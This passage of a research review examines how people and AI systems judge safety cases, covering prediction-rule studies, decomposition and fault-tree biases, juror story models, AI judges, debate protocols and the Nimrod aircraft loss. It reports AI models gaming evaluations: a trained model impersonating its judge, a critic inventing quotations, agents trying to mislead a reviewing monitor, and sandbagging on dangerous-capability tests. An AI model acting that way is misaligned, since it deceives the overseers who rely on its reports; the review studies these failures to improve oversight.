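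The evidence from medicine is less one-sided. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing illness were rarely superior to doctors' judgement. The differences mostly seemed to arise because one method required less evidence to classify a patient as ill. Such a method misses fewer illnesses but raises more false alarms, so the better choice depends on how harmful each mistake is. Likewise, a stricter rule for reviewing safety cases will accept fewer unsafe models but reject more safe ones, so a comparison has to count both kinds of error.

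These formulas also differ from the rules a safety reviewer would use. Most add scores together, so an applicant's good grades can make up for a poor test result. A safety argument may instead need every one of its claims, and strong evidence for nine can't make up for the failure of the tenth. Grove and Meehl did look at formulas in which one factor changes the effect of another. Leaving aside one very large study, their advantage over the experts was only about two percentage points larger than that of simpler formulas. But researchers were predicting grades and diagnoses, which a single factor seldom decides.

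Dawes also says that scores should be added only when a higher score on each factor points to a better outcome, whatever the other scores are. An evaluation of a model that may be sandbagging violates this condition. A failed test of dangerous ability is reassuring if the model was trying, but a model that fails every such test and excels at everything else may be a reason to worry. The reviewer has to decide whether the model was trying before she can count the result for or against safety.

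### When splitting an estimate helps

In the experiments described so far, the experts and the formulas both started from separate pieces of information. Other researchers have studied whether people should split the question itself. For example, to estimate how many car accidents happen in the United States each year, someone can guess directly or estimate a few simpler quantities and multiply them.

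Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly assigned 151 people to work on either a whole problem or its parts. Splitting the problem improved the estimates, especially where people knew little about the subject. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting helped only with some problems. They collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities from 280 people and measured each error as a ratio. A ratio of 2 means that the estimate was twice the true value or half of it. The table gives the average ratios for seven of the ten quantities.

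| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting questions into parts greatly improved some estimates of very large, unfamiliar numbers, and improved the estimates for five of the six numbers in the millions or above. It made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller numbers, in one case by a factor of almost ten.

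MacGregor and Armstrong think that splitting a problem works when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts do not tend to go in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, for example, their product is 44% too high. The Argentine problem failed the second condition because people disagreed as much about each part as others did about the total, so splitting it meant multiplying several hard guesses instead of making one.

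The probability of a catastrophe seems well suited to splitting. Hardly anyone has an intuition about the difference between one in a million and one in ten million per year, and MacGregor and Armstrong mention very small probabilities as another kind of extreme number, though they did not test any. The other two conditions are harder to meet. It may be no easier to judge whether a model could evade the staff who oversee it than whether it could cause severe harm, and one mistaken assumption about the model can bias several estimates in the same direction.

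Estimating a quantity is also very different from estimating the chance that something will happen. A direct guess at the number of car accidents can be wrong by a factor of 93, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. According to the forum review *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, forecasters often multiply the probabilities of several steps to predict a yes-or-no event, but few studies have tested whether this improves their forecasts. The experiments on quantities therefore only modestly support multiplying a reviewer's confidence in each claim.

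### What a list leaves out

Engineers use fault trees to divide the ways a system could fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how people read a fault tree for a car that won't start. Its branches were the battery, the starter, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many had a problem in each branch.

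Students who saw the full tree put about 8 of the 100 cars under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without three of the main branches. They should have put about 47 cars under "all other problems", to include those from the missing branches, but they put only 14 there. Experienced mechanics did better, but raised their estimate by only about half as much as they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not fully correct for the missing branches.

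This is a serious problem for anyone who reviews a safety case from the developer's own diagram, because they may know that the list of hazards could be incomplete and still badly underestimate how much is missing. Fischhoff and colleagues compared trees only with other trees, so their experiment doesn't show that a person who reads the same case as prose would do better. Prose can leave out a hazard just as easily. It would be sensible for some reviewers to list the hazards themselves before they see the developer's list. Barrett and colleagues found their Google Cloud scenario similarly, by modelling the deployed system instead of working only from DeepMind's diagram.

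Detail also affects how likely something seems. In *Fault Trees*, people thought a cause more important when the tree showed it as two separate branches than when it showed the same cause as one. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in 1994 with support theory, according to which people judge the probability of a description of an event, so that different descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. If s(A) is the support a person finds for description A, and B is the alternative, then

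P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A covers two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, the theory adds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the possibilities within a category reminds people of ones they would otherwise have missed, or makes those possibilities more vivid. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%, but the estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the estimate was 32% for the whole category and 53% for the sum of its parts. The true proportions were about 92% natural and 8% unnatural, so splitting the categories made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

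Doctors show the same effect. In a 1995 experiment by Donald Redelmeier and colleagues, physicians read about a woman with abdominal pain and judged the probability of possible diagnoses. When the form named two diagnoses, they gave everything else a probability of 50%. When it named three more, the probabilities they gave those three and everything else totalled 69%.

A developer can thus make a system seem safer by describing one safeguard as five separate measures, and a critic can make it seem more dangerous by dividing one worry into five. When a long list of defeaters lowers a reviewer's confidence, the drop may be partly a reasonable response to dangers she had not thought of and partly an effect of the list's length. To check, she could merge the related items and see whether her confidence changes.

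### The same evidence told as a story

The experiments on trees and lists show how people go wrong when they judge in parts. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied how jurors judge a whole case. They found that jurors build a story from the evidence, often filling gaps with their own assumptions, and then choose the verdict that best fits the story.

In an experiment Pennington and Hastie published in 1988, 130 students heard a summary of a murder trial. The defendant had stabbed a man after a quarrel in a bar and said it was self-defence. Every student heard the same evidence, but the order varied. Story order followed the sequence of events, while witness order followed the testimony, so students heard about the same moment at several points in the trial. The table gives the percentage who found the defendant guilty.

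| | Defence evidence in story order | Defence evidence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution evidence in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution evidence in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Changing only the order of the evidence moved the share of guilty verdicts from 31% to 78%. It also affected how strong each side's case seemed, and one side's case seemed stronger or weaker depending partly on how easily the students could follow the other's. Pennington and Hastie concluded that people are more confident in a story when they can't see a good alternative.

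A developer presenting a safety case has the same advantage as a lawyer who presents her evidence in story order against an opponent who doesn't. The developer presents its evidence as one connected argument, while the evidence against the case is scattered through appendices, other papers and incident reports. In the experiment, however, the share of guilty verdicts was nearly the same whether both sides used story order or neither did. This is another reason for a reviewer to write out a full rival account and read it alongside the developer's case.

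In experiments published in 1992, Pennington and Hastie also compared students who gave one judgement at the end with students who revised theirs after each block of evidence. The first group seemed to judge by constructing a story, while the second adjusted their previous answer up or down. A regulator who asks for separate verdicts on the claims may therefore change how reviewers think as well as what they write. The experiments can't show which group was more accurate because nobody knew the right verdict.

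A verdict can also change how people see the individual pieces of evidence. In a 2004 study by Dan Simon and two colleagues, people judged whether an employee had stolen money from his company. Those who learned of strong physical evidence against him also found unrelated evidence, such as an eyewitness's identification, more convincing. One finding should sometimes affect others, and METR was right to trust Anthropic's other experiments less after learning that one set had methodological problems, because the same company had run them. The evidence in Simon's experiment had no such connection, and people seem to have made it fit the verdict they were leaning towards.

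People can even build a convincing story from noise. In a 2013 study by Jason Dana, Dawes and Nathanial Peterson, students interviewed other students and predicted their grades. Some interviewees secretly chose their answers by a random code. The interviewers did not notice and felt that they had learned something about the person, but they would have predicted better from earlier grades alone. A reviewer could likewise feel that they had learned something from a bad safety case.

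### Scoring the parts and delaying the verdict

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a compromise in 2019, which they call the mediating assessments protocol. It grew out of research on job interviews, and they intended it for large decisions in companies, such as whether to buy another firm. It has three main steps:

1. Before looking at the evidence, the people in charge choose a handful of assessments that the decision should depend on.
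2. They make each assessment from the facts and independently of the others, if possible with different people working on each. They score it against comparable cases, so that "good" means, for example, better than most past acquisitions.
3. They discuss the overall decision only when all the scores are available. They look at the scores together, but do not have to follow a formula.

The second step is meant to stop a strong impression on one point from influencing judgements of all the others, as it did in Simon's experiment. The third lets the decision-makers take account of a rare but decisive fact that the scores miss, as in the broken-leg example. The final verdict is still holistic, but a second reader can at least see which scores the decision-makers had.

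Kahneman had tried a similar idea as a psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been giving each recruit an overall rating that hardly predicted how well he would do. Kahneman told them to ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before going on to the next. The interviewers disliked this, so he let them close their eyes at the end and give an overall rating too. Some months later, he compared the ratings with the views of the recruits' commanders. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old ratings had, and the intuitive rating at the end predicted it as well as the sum did.

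This result only weakly supports delaying the overall judgement. Kahneman changed the questions as well as the order of the ratings, so either change could explain the improvement. Later research on job interviews has the same problem. Interviews with fixed questions and separate scores generally predict performance better than free conversation, but they differ from it in several ways. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony argue mainly from this research, and no published trial seems to have randomly assigned important decisions to either the full protocol or ordinary discussion and compared the results.

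A safety review could follow the protocol fairly easily. Reviewers might separately score the completeness of the hazard list, the quality of the evaluations, the strength of human oversight and the developer's control over later changes to the model, and discuss approval only after they had finished. The review of DeepMind's case suggests one change. When Barrett and colleagues first read the whole paper, they found problems with the framing of the argument that they did not develop in six weeks of structured work. So reviewers should probably read the whole case at the start and write down their doubts, and delay only the verdict.

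### Experiments on safety arguments

Experiments on how people judge safety arguments are very rare. Neither the student ratings that Graydon and Holloway discuss nor Barrett and colleagues' review came from a controlled comparison of the two ways of judging. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned reviewers to judge the same safety case either as a whole or claim by claim, and checked which group found more of its flaws.

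Software engineers have run experiments that come closer. In one, which Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili published in 1995, 48 graduate students looked for faults in documents that specified what software should do. The experimenters already had a list of the faults. Some students used no particular method, some used a general checklist, and some followed detailed instructions for finding one class of fault, with teammates looking for different classes.

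The students with detailed instructions found more faults than the others. They were better at finding the faults they were looking for and no worse at noticing the rest. The students with the checklist did no better than those without a method. Team meetings to combine the findings produced no net gain. These results suggest that dividing up a document helps only if each reviewer has a specific way of searching, and that a checklist adds little. However, later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results, and a software specification is simpler than an argument that an AI model is safe.

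### What carries over to AI safety cases

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains when to expect formulas to outperform human judgement. Meehl's problems had few possible outcomes and machine-readable information, and researchers judged the predictions only on average over many cases. A deployment decision also has few possible outcomes, but it doesn't fit the other two conditions well. Someone has to read a safety case and turn it into scores before a formula can use it, and in the Hodgkin's study that was the part the doctors did well. Success on average also means less when a single error could be catastrophic, because a rule that is right about 99 models could still be wrong about one that causes a disaster.

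Evidence in a safety case also comes from a party with an interest in the decision. Job applicants try to make a good impression too, but unlike developers, they don't choose the tests or how the results are divided up. If a regulator published a scoring rule, developers would learn to write cases that score well, and the scores might then become a worse measure of safety than when the regulator chose the rule. Developers could also learn what impresses a holistic reader, so both methods have this problem.

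Above all, most of these experiments used questions whose answers researchers could look up or learn within a few years. Researchers set the weights in many formulas using past cases with known outcomes. Dawes needed known outcomes even to show that equal weights often do well enough. Human experts also need feedback. Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about the value of intuition, concluded in 2009 that people can trust an expert's intuition only if the field has regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice with prompt feedback to learn them. Chess players and firefighters meet these conditions much better than forecasters of rare political events.

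Reviewers of frontier AI models get very little feedback about severe harm. Suppose a regulator approves 100 systems, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe per year, although the limit is one in ten million. If the risks are independent, there is about a 90% chance that no catastrophe happens in the first year, and the regulator learns almost nothing about how badly its reviewers misjudged the risk. Reviewers could learn much faster from practice cases with planted flaws, though only about the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

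## Can AI systems check what a human reviewer cannot?

AI models can read a long safety case in minutes, so they could take over some of the checking that human reviewers lack the time or expertise to do. Researchers have mostly studied having one model judge the argument, or having two models debate it in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Both methods help with some questions whose answers are known, but no one seems to have published an experiment that tests either on an AI safety case. AI systems may soon write safety cases too, which would create new problems for whoever judges them.

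### AI judges with and without a list of claims

The most direct comparison of whole and claim-by-claim judgement by AI models comes from Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. Each model received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to say whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A candidate that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. Zhang tested four kinds of instruction:

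- **Whole answer:** judge the candidate by a rubric that names correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without listing its claims.
- **Answer side:** list the claims in the candidate and look for each one in the reference.
- **Reference side:** list the claims in the reference and look for each one in the candidate.
- **Both sides:** do both.

The questions came from three public datasets, 200 from each, and every question had two candidate responses. One dataset, ASQA, contains ambiguous questions with several correct answers. For each ASQA question, one candidate copied the reference and the other gave only half of the answers. The table shows how often each model chose the right label on ASQA.

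| Model | Answer side | Whole answer | Both sides | Reference side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 80.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 75.5% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | – | – |

The whole-answer rubric beat answer-side checking by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points, and reference-side checking beat the rubric by 12.5 to 21.25 points. Answer-side checking probably did badly because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, so a model that checks only those claims finds nothing wrong. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers with answer-side checking. In a smaller test with two Claude models, telling them to check for completeness did not close the gap.

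On TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, answer-side checking beat the rubric by 0.5 to 3.25 points, a difference that was statistically significant for only two of the four models. A misconception appears in the candidate's answer, so a model that checks each claim in the answer will come across it.

Zhang made the incomplete ASQA answers by cutting the reference answers in half, and reference-side checking looks for almost exactly this fault. Zhang also labelled 60 candidates by hand and accepted nine ASQA answers that were correct but incomplete. One gave the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but did not mention its passage, which the reference also covered. Under these labels, the ranking of the methods reversed for all three models tested with every method, with answer-side checking first and reference-side checking last. The differences were only a few answers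 out of 60, but they show the best method depends on whether an omission counts as an error.

Omissions matter in a safety case, but the reviewer has no reference answer to compare it with. An independently written list of hazards could partly substitute for one. A model could then find hazards that are on the list but missing from the case, though not those missing from both. It might also raise many false alarms. When Zhang's models judged newly written answers, reference-side checking marked most of the full answers as incomplete, though some may really have been incomplete.

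Even the claim-by-claim versions were not fully decomposed in the sense used here, because the model chose the final label itself and the output format put that label before the list of claims. Zhang therefore compared ways of instructing a model and did not test a rule for combining its verdicts.

### How debate is supposed to work

A reviewer who has no reference answer could still get help from an AI system that argues against the case. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, a human judge picks the winner, and the winner receives the reward. The three researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that training would favour the truth.

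In a recursive debate, the systems break the question down until the judge can answer part of it:

1. Alice, the first system, makes a claim and divides it into smaller claims that together imply it.
2. Bob, the second system, picks a smaller claim that he says is false.
3. Alice divides that claim in turn, and they repeat the process until they reach one that a person can check.
4. The judge checks this one claim. Bob wins if it is false, and Alice wins if it is true.

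*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing it step by step. Bob then disputes a single step, which calls a standard library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up which version the company runs, not understand the whole change.

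If Alice divides each claim into ten, and they do this for three levels, her argument has 1,000 claims at the bottom. The judge follows the strict rule for decomposed judgement but checks just one of these claims. This is reliable only if Bob can find a false claim whenever there is one.

### When neither side can find the flaw

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when Bob can't find the flaw in Alice's argument. In their example, Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to 8,632 into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob works out that 8,633 is 89 × 97, points to the range that contains 89, and wins.

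Now suppose the number has hundreds of digits and is the product of two large primes. Nobody knows a fast way to find its factors, so Bob can't say which range contains one. Fast tests such as Miller–Rabin can still show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, so both systems can tell that one of Alice's claims is false. Neither can find which one, so Bob has to guess, and Alice nearly always wins.

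If the number were prime, Alice could divide it up in the same way and Bob would also fail to find a factor, so the judge learns almost nothing from his failure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

In this example, testing the whole claim gives the right answer and searching through its parts does not. Reviewers of a safety case could be in a similar position if they had strong evidence that a model was dangerous but could not find the mistake in a long argument that it was safe. They should then reject the argument's conclusion, even if every claim they had checked had passed.

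### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve the problem by changing Bob's task. In their prover-estimator debate, Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only has to give probabilities for them. Alice then chooses one for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. Her reward in each round depends on how far off Bob was, and she gets it only if she named the right direction. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

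Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither system can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides another flaw in the next round, he is off by at most about one point. She earns very little, even though Bob has not found the flaw. He can also say he is certain the ten claims are not all true, which is consistent with giving each a 90% chance because the lower Fréchet bound for ten such claims is zero.

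The theorem has two parts. An honest Alice can earn a guaranteed average reward whatever Bob does, as long as she can answer all the smaller questions herself and her argument is "stable". And for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob, with a limited amount of extra computation, who holds her average reward to

average reward ≤ P(Alice is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

Here d is the depth of the argument, ρ is the limit on how unstable it may be, and η is a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more. Alice therefore can't earn much more by making her argument harder to follow. This part holds even if her argument is unstable.

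An argument is ρ-stable if errors in the smaller claims, each with a probability of at most ε, change the verdict on the larger claim with a probability of at most ρε. If the larger claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4, because many studies would have to be wrong to change the majority. If the larger claim depends on ten smaller claims all being true, ρ is 10, because a single error overturns it. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the depth. At a depth of three, the drug example needs about 64 debates. The claim that depends on all ten smaller claims needs about 1,000, which is no better than letting Bob pick claims at random.

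This is discouraging for strict safety cases. By this definition, Bloomfield and Rushby's deductive steps are as unstable as an argument can be, because the upper claim depends on every claim below it. A case with several lines of argument, each sufficient by itself, would be much more stable. If a developer's only argument is correct but unstable, the protocol rejects it. Wrongly rejecting a case is safer than wrongly accepting one, but it could block a safe model.

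The proof also assumes that the human answers correctly in the last round and that training finds the strategies it describes. Its guarantees are averages over many questions, so they do not show that the winner of a particular debate is right, and a regulator deciding whether to approve a model has only one question. Bob's extra computation grows very quickly with the number of claims in each step, and for ten claims, one factor in the formula is about a billion.

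An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of the way it defined stability. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed the error. Even specialists can miss a flaw in a short mathematical argument, where it is much clearer what counts as a mistake than in a safety case.

### People and models as judges of debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 people, that tested whether debate could correct mistaken beliefs. Participants chose between two conflicting statements about a little-known technology, and about half began with a false belief about it. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In a comparison called consultancy, a single copy argued for one statement, which could be the false one. Other AI models judged similar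 debates. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | What the judge read | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people voting, weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

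Debate helped people, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time, and some of their gain may reflect their low starting point. The changes for consultancy and for Claude Sonnet 4 were not statistically significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, in which people's accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with consultancy.

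Discussion among the judges did not reliably improve their accuracy. People who had read a debate were right 63.0% of the time before they talked it over and 62.2% afterwards. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. A copy that held the minority view often gave it up, whether or not that view was right. But panels of seven judges drawn from five models did become more accurate through discussion. A regulator who uses several AI judges should therefore choose different models and collect their verdicts before letting them confer.

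*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. More rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single good objection may be as useful as a long debate.

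The human reviewer of a safety case could use an AI critic in the same way, to find objections for a counter-case. An objection that identifies a missing hazard would be especially valuable, because checking the developer's own claims would not reveal that hazard. But the reviewer would still need to be able to check the objection.

### What models learn when they have to convince a judge

Unlike those experiments, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained models to win, using mathematics problems with known answers. A Gemini model, called Alice, earned a reward whenever a weaker Gemini model accepted Alice's solution. This training did not use the known answers, which served only to measure what Alice had learned.

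Alice learned to persuade the judge. She began inserting comments in which she pretended to be the judge, and by 30% of the way through training she did so about 90% of the time. The judge's own written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

Kenton and colleagues then added Bob, a critic who received a higher reward when the judge rejected Alice's solution. The judge remained accurate for much longer, and Alice's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed nearly half of the gap. Alice's accuracy also stayed near its peak, whereas without Bob it fell. This matters more than the higher peak because, in practice, nobody would know the correct answers or when to stop training.

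But Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early tests he won almost every time by writing at great length, until the team limited his critiques to 150 words. When the judge was especially weak, he invented quotations from Alice's solution and wrote his accusations in capital letters. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to such tricks unless developers restrict the players. They add that sound reasoning may be harder to tell from persuasive reasoning on questions less clear-cut than mathematics.

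When an AI writes a safety case and no opponent challenges it, the setup resembles consultancy, in which people did no better after reading the AI's arguments than before. If a system can write an equally convincing case for a safe model and a dangerous one, a reviewer who finds its case convincing has learned nothing about whether the model is safe.

Models may be less convincing when they argue against their own beliefs, as the title of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests. The paper's experiment used subjective questions, which have no correct answer. Even if the effect holds for factual questions, it would not protect against a model that sincerely believes a false claim about safety.

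### Convincing assessments that are wrong

Bowkis and colleagues consider what could happen if AI systems do most of the research behind a safety case. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents studies the next and helps produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. The assessment could be a safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it could be convincing and badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

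They contrast hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which people's judgement is unreliable, with crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, and with fuzzy tasks that are easy to supervise. Recognising a bus in a picture is a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise, because people can do it even though nobody can define exactly what makes a picture show a bus. The hard-to-supervise tasks include combining correlated evidence and deciding what a test shows about a model's behaviour in deployment.

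Breaking such a task down may leave questions that are just as difficult. Researchers often study a small model they have deliberately trained to misbehave. A reviewer may then have to judge how relevant the experiment is to a much more capable model that nobody trained to misbehave. Experts could disagree about this even if they agreed on every detail of the experiment, but debate depends on the judge being able to answer the last question correctly. Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking a task down is useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether they are in this kind of research.

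An agent trained on reviewers' approval loses mainly the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's work contains 90 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 10 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers find 82 of the 100 errors and miss 18. Training then removes 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, matching the rates at which reviewers catch them, which leaves nine of each. Reviewers now find only nine errors and may conclude that the work is about nine times better, but the number they miss has only halved, from 18 to nine.

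This example may be too optimistic, since it assumes that training creates no new errors. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment without a critic, Alice made mistakes more often as she got better at hiding them from the judge.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that a person would not. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers may not think to look for such mistakes. They may also have to review far more research than people could produce, some of it using concepts they don't understand.

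Human research contains errors too, and science has usually corrected them eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers of very capable AI can't rely on this process, because a mistaken assessment could lead them to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. This argument is convincing for a model that hides its aims until it can cause severe harm, but less convincing for milder faults, which do appear in ordinary use. They also don't establish how often AI research would contain such errors, or whether it would contain more than human research.

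To find out, they suggest an exercise in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for the errors with AI help. They also suggest giving non-specialists AI help with tasks that only experts can grade. Both would produce the feedback that reviewers of real safety cases rarely get.

### Where automated research already works

The evidence for research by AI systems is better on problems that people can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results.

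For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The benefits carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not try out and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

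In a further test, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for the plan of using one generation to align the next, though the agent had been optimising for the same kind of audit.

Chen and colleagues' controls on the agents could be useful for AI-written safety cases. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the results. Another AI system compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. Similarly, a developer could require an agent to state in advance which tests a safety claim depends on and what results would count against it.

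Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods they reported came from an attempt they had identified as cheating. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor was also based on Claude Opus 4.8 and might have the same blind spots as the agents. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

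They acknowledge that their results may not extend to the hard-to-supervise tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe. People had already decided which ten problems mattered and had chosen and validated tests for each, and a method succeeded if it improved the scores. A reviewer could reasonably use such agents to strengthen the evidence for a claim that already has a good test. The agents' success is much weaker evidence that they could notice a problem the safety case had left out.

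## How have unsound safety cases come to be accepted?

People accepted unsound safety cases long before AI systems could write them. The best-documented example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. The year after its authors finished the case, a Nimrod caught fire in the air and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who approved the safety case had hardly examined it. The Nimrod therefore mainly shows what happens when nobody properly applies either holistic or decomposed judgement. Researchers who read other safety cases closely found subtler faults.

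### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was on a routine mission over Afghanistan when fuel touched a hot pipe in its lower fuselage and ignited. The crew could not reach that part of the aircraft, which had no automatic fire suppression. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, though it might have leaked from a coupling.

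The danger had built up over twenty years. The manufacturer fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969. Its successor company connected a cooling unit to the duct in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

BAE Systems, the aerospace company that had inherited the design, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost several hundred thousand pounds. According to Haddon-Cave, the crews and engineers who operated the aircraft took no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed.

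According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems delivered its work with 40% of the hazards still "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of a fire caused by the hot duct. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left like this.

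The handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. The ministry's team had not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

The ministry's team then had to decide what to do about the outstanding hazards, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave said in his 2017 speech that the ministry had outsourced the safety case entirely to the manufacturer. But by his earlier account, the ministry's team itself made the final misjudgement about the fatal hazard.

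Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case seemed like a formality. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that Haddon-Cave called the work on the safety case "archaeological", because it mostly involved collecting old design documents and included little fresh analysis.

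Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Suppose a design flaw gives a fleet a 2% chance of a fatal fire each year. The fleet still has about a 55% chance of flying for 30 years without one. The Nimrods had carried the permanent refuelling equipment for only about half of that time, and at the same assumed rate, the chance of 15 years without a fatal fire is about 74%. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which people came to treat as normal because none had led to a disaster.

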